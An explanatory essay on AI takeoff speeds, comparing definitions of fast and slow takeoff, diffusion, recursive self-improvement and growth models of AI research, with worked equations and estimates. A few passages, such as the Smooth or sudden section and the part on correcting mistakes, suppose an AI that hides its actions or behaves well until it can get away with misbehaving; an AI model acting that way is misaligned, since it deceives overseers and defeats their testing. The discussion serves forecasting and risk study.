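An invented history shows how far the definitions can diverge. In January 2029, AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive work. On 1 June 2034, AI reaches human level on all of it, and nine days later AI is superintelligent. Four rival companies make this crossing in the same month, and thousands of other businesses use their models. World output grows as follows:

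| January | World output (2030 = 100) | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | – |
| 2031 | 107 | 7% |
| 2032 | 120 | 12% |
| 2033 | 148 | 23% |
| 2034 | 200 | 35% |
| 2035 | 320 | 60% |
| 2036 | 700 | 119% |

| Definition | Relevant fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Nine days from human level to superintelligence | Fast |
| Christiano | Output doubles from 2030 to 2034, and the first one-year doubling begins later in 2034 | Slow |
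| Davidson | Five years and five months from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Gradual, though he sets no cut-off |
| Yudkowsky | Sudden, but four companies cross together | Not a hard takeoff |
| Hanson | Very fast growth across the whole economy | Close to his forecast |

A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition but fast by Christiano's. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2034 and superintelligence in 2054, and that strict rules keep AI out of most workplaces in between. Output grows by 3% a year until the rules collapse, then doubles in a single year. A reported probability of "fast takeoff" therefore means little without a definition.

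### How quick a "slow" takeoff can be

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies Christiano's test to a simple case. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people. The total therefore rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and a little growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

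Even a takeoff that counts as slow would bring rapid growth. AI alone would add about 2% to output in the first of those four years, then 7%, 20% and 50%, and 100% in the year after. About two-thirds of the rise over the first four years would come in the fourth, and in the first two the economy would just seem to be doing well. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. Total output would not have doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. In this model, the line between slow and fast is at roughly threefold annual growth in AI output.

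The LessWrong post about the term "slow" argues that the term misleads people for this reason. Its author had long thought a slow takeoff meant one that takes more calendar time. Christiano expected both longer timelines and smoother progress, so people came to confuse the two. The post argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because companies use AI to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sudden takeoff they start only near the end. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", instead.

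Yudkowsky has a related complaint about Christiano's claim that AI affects the world sooner in a slow takeoff. He points out that "sooner" here means longer before superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, as measured from today.

Changing the adjective would help only a little. One commenter on the post said that some people call anything over ten years slow, while others call anything over six months slow. Another recalled Christiano's comparison to an industrial revolution a hundred times faster. If the original took 150 years, that would be 18 months, although a third commenter thought Christiano meant more like five to ten years. The best suggestion in the thread is to drop the labels and give the time between a named start and end.

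### Smooth or sudden

A takeoff's duration also doesn't specify the shape of its curve. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a soft takeoff as a continuous rise in investment and ability, in which the world already looks strange by the time AGI arrives. A hard takeoff is more like a phase change, such as water freezing.

Christiano argues that takeoff will be smooth because a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first, and a slightly worse AGI would already have almost as much effect. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse version but denies that it will have nearly the same effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago. An hour earlier it could almost do so, but it was of little use as a source of power. He applies the same reasoning to deception. An AI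 that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, but a small gain in skill may let it hide everything and act.

Yudkowsky's best evidence is that humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select their AI systems for it, so useful but imperfect systems should appear along the way. Yudkowsky regards this as a guess about one path that AI might take. Christiano's reply seems right about the chatbots and coding tools of the last few years, which companies sold long before they were reliable. It is a weaker answer to the point about deception, because nobody is trying to build and sell an AI that is moderately good at deceiving its owners.

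Whether progress looks smooth depends partly on how it is measured. Sarma and colleagues cite research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. When researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the improvement looked steady. The hacking tests of 2026 show the same contrast. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but on Irregular's separate challenges the two differed only in degree. For someone defending a network, whether a model passes or fails may matter more than how smoothly its underlying ability improves.

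### One project or many

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2008 mostly about whether one project could pull away from all the others. In Sotala's summary, Hanson doubts that a leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He argues that each great transition has given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the one before. After farming reached Europe, the invading farmers made up perhaps 20–50% of the population. Western Europe, which began the Industrial Revolution, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4% today, though it gained more in income. He thinks the advantage shrinks because people copy each other's ideas more easily and depend on each other for more of what they need.

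Yudkowsky agrees that an ordinary company can't pull far ahead, because it creates little of the progress it uses. In the summary's example, a company that creates only 1% of that progress and buys the rest speeds up by only 0.5% when its own staff become 50% more productive. But an AI that did all of its own research would get the whole 50%, and could use it to make the next improvement. He also expects AIs of different designs to find it hard to exchange what they have learned, so one AI's gains wouldn't easily spread to others.

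*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson extrapolates from past economic transitions without giving a mechanism. Nobody would use the history of economic growth to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York. Hanson replied that his critic offered no other basis for estimating takeoff speed. Both points are fair, and the estimate has to come from studying how AI research works.

Up to late 2026, events have looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once AI does most AI research. People still do much of that research, so this record is only weak evidence against it.

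### Capability inside companies, effects outside

AI can improve quickly inside a company while the economy hardly changes. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate takeoff, which is how fast capabilities improve, from diffusion, which is how fast people put them to use. If takeoff is rapid and diffusion is slow, outsiders see little of the progress until companies decide to release their systems.

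The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for slow diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their thesis that a long causal chain lies between an increase in AI capability and its effect on society, because both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the chain with programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses it is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with it. Later, people adapt to the technology, perhaps by having software made to fit each user. Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

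Regulation, liability, retraining and construction can delay each step. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Denmark found minimal economic effects through early 2024. These facts are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early years of a technology that later has far larger effects.

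*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Electricity could not redesign a factory to make better use of itself, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt to each workplace and remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption. It is unclear how many it could remove, since an AI that can write a perfect application to a regulator still has to wait for the regulator's decision.

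The diffusion argument is also weaker for harms than for benefits. A hospital has to buy an AI, test it and train its staff before patients benefit, whereas a criminal who breaks into the hospital's network needs one working model and doesn't need anyone's approval. Deployment by one attacker may take an afternoon, although Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is still deployment and that the hospital can strengthen its defences.

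Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow but draws the opposite conclusion. In his example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time on bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass institutions, and he expects the change after that to be abrupt and fatal. Slow diffusion makes a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense more likely, because it prevents the earlier four-year doubling.

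Cotra thinks most of the disagreement about AI risk now comes from different views of how long this interval, from AGI to real effects on the world, will last. Even many people who are relaxed about AI expect something called AGI within ten years. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of technological progress then follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical work of making chips and machines as well, so the change takes years and people see it coming. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will only speed up research modestly or keep it from slowing down.

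She is probably right that the word "timelines" obscures this disagreement, particularly since people who predict the earliest dates for AGI often use a weaker definition of it, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer. But real effects could take a long time to appear either because people are slow to use a very capable AI or because AI stays near human level for a long time. Sarma and colleagues describe the second possibility as a "persistent bottleneck", with perhaps a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligence. The economy would look equally quiet to an outsider in both cases, but if slow deployment were the only delay, a few companies would already have extremely powerful AI.

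### Why the speed matters

Speed affects how much warning people get. In a gradual takeoff, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and involve governments. In a sudden one, transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still holds that it is thirty years away. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests measuring the warning as the time between senior officials realising what is coming and the first AIs that could take over the world. That interval depends on politics as well as technology, which makes it hard to forecast but useful for planning. Christiano, the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, still gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

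Takeoff speed also limits how many mistakes people can correct. If a company needs three months to find a dangerous fault, fix it and check the repair, a two-year takeoff allows eight attempts and a two-month takeoff allows none. Hanson thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal when an AI's aims differ from its owners'. That is reasonable if weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones. If an AI behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving, as Yudkowsky fears, extra years of testing help much less.

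Takeoff speed affects the distribution of power because it determines how large a technological advantage a lead provides. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI doubles the normal pace of technology, that lead equals one year of ordinary progress, and the country's rivals can probably cope. If AI produces 400 years of progress in each calendar year, the same lead equals 200 years of ordinary progress, and Cotra thinks a lead of that size in weapons would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else.

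A slow takeoff also poses a problem, because it leaves many governments and companies competing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the process would likely be muddled and hard to control, with plenty of chances to influence events but nobody able to decide the outcome.

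## The theory of AI that improves AI

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI may come to do the work of building AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from it. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

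Yudkowsky calls this loop recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant changes that make a system better at improving itself rather than better at its tasks. A chess program that learns new openings plays better chess but is no better at writing chess programs, whereas a model that finds a faster way to train models shortens the next round of improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies the term more broadly, to any use of AI in building AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon run out.

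Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is and how long it takes to build. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) shows why the size of the gains matters. Suppose the first machine scores 100, the second scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines go on improving forever, but none scores more than 200.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010. As Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, he argued that human-level AI will come before long, followed soon by AI smarter than most people and soon after that by AI far beyond people, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. The last step relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.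 If every system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 73 generations are enough for a thousandfold increase. But the thesis doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Those 73 generations would take 73 years at one a year, but less than a year and a half at one a week.

Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought Turing was only slightly better at design, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one case from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easiest, can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence, but point out that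 it has to hold only until AI is far beyond people. Like Lewis, they also doubt that a scale of ability has equal units. Without them, "10% more intelligent" has no meaning, and the same problem affects most of the theory.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom put the argument in the form of a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate at which intelligence grows. This is true by definition, so the argument for a rapid transition depends entirely on how the two quantities change.

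According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, Bostrom expects effort to rise, first because human-level AI will attract money and researchers, and then because AI will do more of the research itself. He calls the point after which an AI's own work drives most of its improvement the "crossover". He expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall, because a single missing insight might make everything else work, an AI could quickly learn from the text people have already written, and its owners could buy more hardware. He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years.

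The guide sets out the argument in ten steps. It calls one the most controversial: that when AI reaches human level, its progress will either already be explosive or soon bring it to crossover. A company can be far from crossover even if its product helps its staff improve that product. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The loop matters only if the product does a large share of the work of improving it.

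### Copies, speed and spare hardware

Even an AI no smarter than a person would have advantages over human researchers. A company could copy it cheaply, whereas a new human researcher takes more than 20 years to raise and educate. The several hundred million copies Karnofsky describes would be a far larger research workforce than any that exists.

An AI might also think faster. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether such minds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computer hardware. They would surely need less, but they couldn't cut the time a million-fold, to 47 seconds, because nobody can build a chip that fast. The writer Kevin Kelly argues more generally that slower processes would soon limit what faster thought can achieve. How much they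 would limit it is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for software and hardware.

Spare hardware is a weaker reason to expect a rapid transition. Bostrom suggested that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers. A commenter on the guide replied that an AI's builders would have used any cheap hardware and available text before it reached human level. Today's developers have done roughly that, using enormous computing clusters and much of the text on the internet. Another commenter suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal more resources, but thought this would matter for a small group and not for a project with a government's budget.

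### The growth equation

Whether a feedback loop explodes depends on how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Let A be the ability of AI and dA/dt the rate at which it grows. A simple equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall speed, and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is zero, A grows by the same amount every year. If p is between zero and one, A grows by more each year, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is one, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last.

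In that case A becomes infinite on a finite date, which a little calculus can find. Rearranging the equation gives dA/A^p = k dt. Adding up both sides from the starting level A0 gives

(A0^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

When p is above one, 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks to zero as A grows without limit. What remains is the time T at which A becomes infinite:

T = 1 / (k(p − 1)A0^(p−1))

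Korotayev used the case where p is two to model world population. In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5, so ability initially grows at a rate of 50% a year.

| p | Years to grow tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 122 | 3,996 | Never |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 19.9 | 59.6 | Never |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 | Never |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.996 | 4 |
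| 2 | 1.8 | 1.998 | 1.999998 | 2 |

It would be hard to tell from early data whether an explosion was coming. In the tenfold column, the first tenfold gain takes about a year longer with p at 0.9 than with p at 1.1. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference, and the two paths separate clearly only later.

Bostrom's own example shows how much depends on the assumption about recalcitrance. Suppose that people alone would double an AI's intelligence, I, every 18 months. At crossover the AI supplies as much effort as they do, and after that its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose also that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling one halves the other. If intelligence is 1 at crossover, then

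dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

This equation reproduces the figures that Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. If recalcitrance stays constant, the first I on the right side of the equation disappears. Intelligence then doubles in 10.5 months but takes more than 13 years to grow a thousandfold.

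Bostrom based his claim that recalcitrance falls on past progress in hardware and software. He took that progress to mean that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. According to *Summary*, an EA Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad replies that exponential gains in hardware have brought much smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

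Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes ability would really become infinite. A physical limit or something else would stop the growth first. But an equation that eventually fails can still be accurate for a while, just as an exponential equation can describe the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

### When AI supplies the researchers

The growth equation doesn't explain why p should have any particular value. For that, recent work borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research advances technology:

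dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most one because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β is above zero because people find the easiest ideas first. Economists call the first effect "stepping on toes" and the second "fishing out". Because A has an exponent below one, progress can't even stay exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. In Jones's model, exponential progress continues only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows exponentially.

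Now let AI do all the research, and let A be its computational efficiency, or how much work it gets out of a given computer. The amount of AI labour is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again with p = 1 + λ − β. Here p exceeds one whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of ideas.

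For instance, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Growth is then about 1.15 times as fast as before, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.8 instead, the growth rate would fall by about 13% with each doubling, and progress would slow even though AI did all the research.

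The exponent p is easy to confuse with the returns to software research, especially because Ord writes p as r, a letter other researchers use for the returns. The returns are the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research input, which in this model is λ/β. They exceed one if and only if p does, but they don't determine how quickly the explosion comes. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the returns are 1.5 and p is 1.2. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the returns are also 1.5, but p is 1.1, and efficiency takes twice as long to become infinite from the same start.

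Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this loop with hardware held constant. If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, a shortage of chips won't prevent an explosion. However, the equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ord says it also models efficiency, not intelligence. An AI that becomes a million times cheaper to run gives its owners a million times as many researchers, but they are no more intelligent than before. Ord sees this as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

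### Why the length of a round matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round the loop, so the volume rises in steps. People rarely notice steps this short, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

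If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, A is still finite on any given date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that A starts at 2, each round adds A² to it, and a round takes a year. Over the first four years A grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, and it keeps growing faster after that. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with t in years, A becomes infinite after six months.

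Ord proves that A becomes infinite on a finite date only if the gains from all the rounds add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero too slowly for the total to be finite, so A never becomes infinite on a finite date, however large the gains are. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and A becomes infinite by then even if each round adds only one point.

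The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of this kind in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

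A minimum generation time removes the infinity. Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips:

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
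| 5 | – | 512 times |

The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, the limited version grows exponentially at a steady four doublings a year, which is still eight times its initial rate.

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time. Generation times range from seconds, when an AI rewrites the software around a fixed model, to months for a better training method and decades for a new type of chip-making machine. The short generations change only a small part of the system, so they should soon run out of improvements. He suggests that growth might start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, settle into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

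Growth can still be faster than exponential without a vertical line. Growth is faster than exponential whenever the percentage gain keeps rising from round to round, even if the rounds never get shorter. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it has grown about 310-fold. In the equation with p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical line, but Ord's result shows that this isn't true in general. No finite amount of data can settle whether a vertical line is coming, since later rounds may behave differently.

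Ord's result corrects the theory, but it is only limited reassurance. In Solomonoff's example, the minimum has no effect until computers are 16 times as fast. Ord himself notes that AI research running at a constant ten times its normal speed would make a decade of progress every year. The result's most useful consequence is practical, since companies know how long they take to train a new model, and Ord suggests that governments could require them to report it.

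### Improvement spread over many contributors

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was also about the self-improvement loop, because Hanson expected improvements to come from many contributors. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he asked why the argument for an intelligence explosion shouldn't apply to any tool that helps people build better tools. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed such a self-improving set of computer tools, but his laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. In his later review of Bostrom's book, Hanson again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

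Yudkowsky uses the term "intelligence combustion" for a position he attributes to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with billions of intelligent people reinvesting what they gain. In this view, replacing some of them with machines would not change that pattern, but the growth rate would rise gradually as AIs took over more of the world's thinking.

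Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but none gave them larger brains, faster neurons or better ways of learning. An AI could use its gains to build larger networks, faster processors and better algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper. He also argues from evolution that intelligence doesn't get drastically harder to improve as it increases. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also a poor guide to how hard engineers will find the same task.

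The reply is a reason to think growth could be faster than in the past, but not that a single project would get all of it. That outcome depends on how much of a company's progress comes from its own AI and how quickly its rivals get the same ideas, both of which researchers can measure.

### Would a weaker self-improver come first?

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research, and even that this will lead to runaway growth, but he denies that it will happen suddenly. According to Astral Codex Ten, his reason is that an AI that is modestly good at improving itself will arrive before one that excels at it. AI should therefore speed up research slightly at first, then considerably, then enormously. On this view, AI has already begun to improve AI, and the process will accelerate gradually.

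Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 rounds it has about 45 with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A tiny difference in the quality of an AI might have a similarly large effect. He also thinks the mediocre stage could be very short, perhaps a month or even an hour.

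The Chicago reactor in Yudkowsky's example also shows why generation time matters. Its factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew this slowly only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor.

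Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts the comparison with neutrons because a reactor constantly loses neutrons, while an AI keeps its discoveries, so nothing corresponds to a reaction that dies out. He also thinks a weaker AI could do much of the work. In some laboratories, interns do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems. In the growth equation, too, the time needed for a limited gain does not change abruptly at p = 1. A thousandfold gain takes 19.9 years when p is 0.9, 13.8 years when it is 1 and 10 years when it is 1.1.

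But research may speed up suddenly even if AI's share of the work rises smoothly. Suppose research consists of steps that must be done in sequence, and AI does its steps almost instantly. When AI does half the work, the half left to people takes as long as before, so research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so AI could take over more and more of the work for years before research sped up dramatically. This would produce some of the sudden acceleration Yudkowsky expects, even without a threshold in intelligence.

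Christiano has been right so far about the order of events. OpenAI's Codex, an AI system that writes code, was probably making AI research a little easier by early 2022, so the stage in which AI is mediocre at AI research has already lasted years rather than a month. It is still unclear how long AI will take to go from doing most of the research to doing all of it, and finding out requires data from inside the AI companies.

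### Diminishing returns

Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Because proponents predict very fast growth through many orders of magnitude, he thinks their claim is initially improbable and needs very strong evidence. A commenter on *Summary* replied that economic growth has been accelerating for most of history, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. This reply is weak, because world population growth also accelerated for two thousand years, then stopped accelerating in the 1960s. Another commenter made the better point that even a few days of explosive growth might be dangerous if they took AI beyond human control. Growth that stopped at ten times human ability would refute the hypothesis Thorstad attacks but could still be a disaster.

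He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains.

But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is the true one, and Ord's condition for a vertical line gives the same answer on both, because a quantity grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does. However, METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes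 on the kinds of task in the test, even if that AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Thorstad is therefore right to ask proponents which quantity they expect to explode.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. The slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed, so if nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and physics also sets limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom. These are good reasons to doubt unlimited growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still mean a decade of progress per year, which is the pace that worries Ord. How much bottlenecks would slow progress is an empirical question, and the most important bottleneck for software is probably computing power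 for experiments.

Thorstad's best-known argument is that ideas get harder to find. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as much research by the end of the period. He argues that AI researchers will face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people who work on them.

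He is probably right about that, but Jones's equation already includes the effect, as β, and still allows an explosion if λ is larger than β. The chip figures suggest that it sometimes is. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings in those 43 years. An 18-fold increase in research is only about four doublings, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip capacity. If the chips had been doing the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problems. This calculation ignores the money and factories that chip-making also required, and it concerns hardware, so it doesn't establish the returns for AI software. But it does show that progress can accelerate while research productivity falls, and that the argument depends on the relative sizes of λ and β, which researchers can try to estimate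 from data.

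## Growth models fitted to data

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to predict takeoff speed, which he measured as the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. He took growth equations like Jones's, assigned a number to every quantity in them and simulated the result. Later researchers have replaced many of his numbers but kept much of his approach.

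### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson assumed that some very large amount of computing would have been enough to train an AGI even with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. The effective compute in the largest training run is the quality of the software multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent. Takeoff lasts as long as it takes to close the gap in effective compute between the 20% system and an AGI. Davidson's best guess was that this gap is 10,000-fold, but he thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

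He worked out that time in stages:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model of human investment, with no help from AI | 12 |
| The same model, with AI automating more work as it improves | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The feedback loop causes the drop from 12 years to 5, since nothing else changes between those two rows. The runs vary widely around the median, with a tenth taking less than 10 months and another tenth taking more than 12 years.

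Takeoff was also faster in simulations where AGI was easier to build. If AGI needs little more computing than today's largest training runs, the gap can't be wide. Companies would also still be using only a small share of the world's AI chips for their largest training runs, so they could cross much of the gap by using more chips. This supports Cotra's view that short timelines and fast takeoffs go together.

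The model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Some of his inputs were soon out of date. The model assumed that investors would take notice of AI around 2034, but they did so within a year or two of his report. He also left out training data, delays in deployment and any sudden discovery that makes computing power matter less.

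### Estimates of the returns to software research

Most later work holds hardware fixed and focuses on the returns to software research, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. Estimating them means comparing the growth of cumulative research effort in a chosen field with the fall in the computing needed for a given result. If cumulative effort doubled twice in a decade while the computing needed halved three times, the returns were 1.5.

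Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made such comparisons for computer chess and computer vision. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, gave a range based on several fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models. Tadepalli collected these figures and made his own:

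| Source | Central estimate | Range | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several fields of AI |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, adjusted |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly language models |

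Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. The rows are not fully independent, because Ho and Davidson each worked on two of these studies and several of the estimates draw on the same computer-vision data. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while Davidson and Houlden set theirs to run from a third of their central guess to three times it.

Their guess depends on a chain of judgements:

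| Consideration | Estimate so far |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, as measured | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to find new gains on | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

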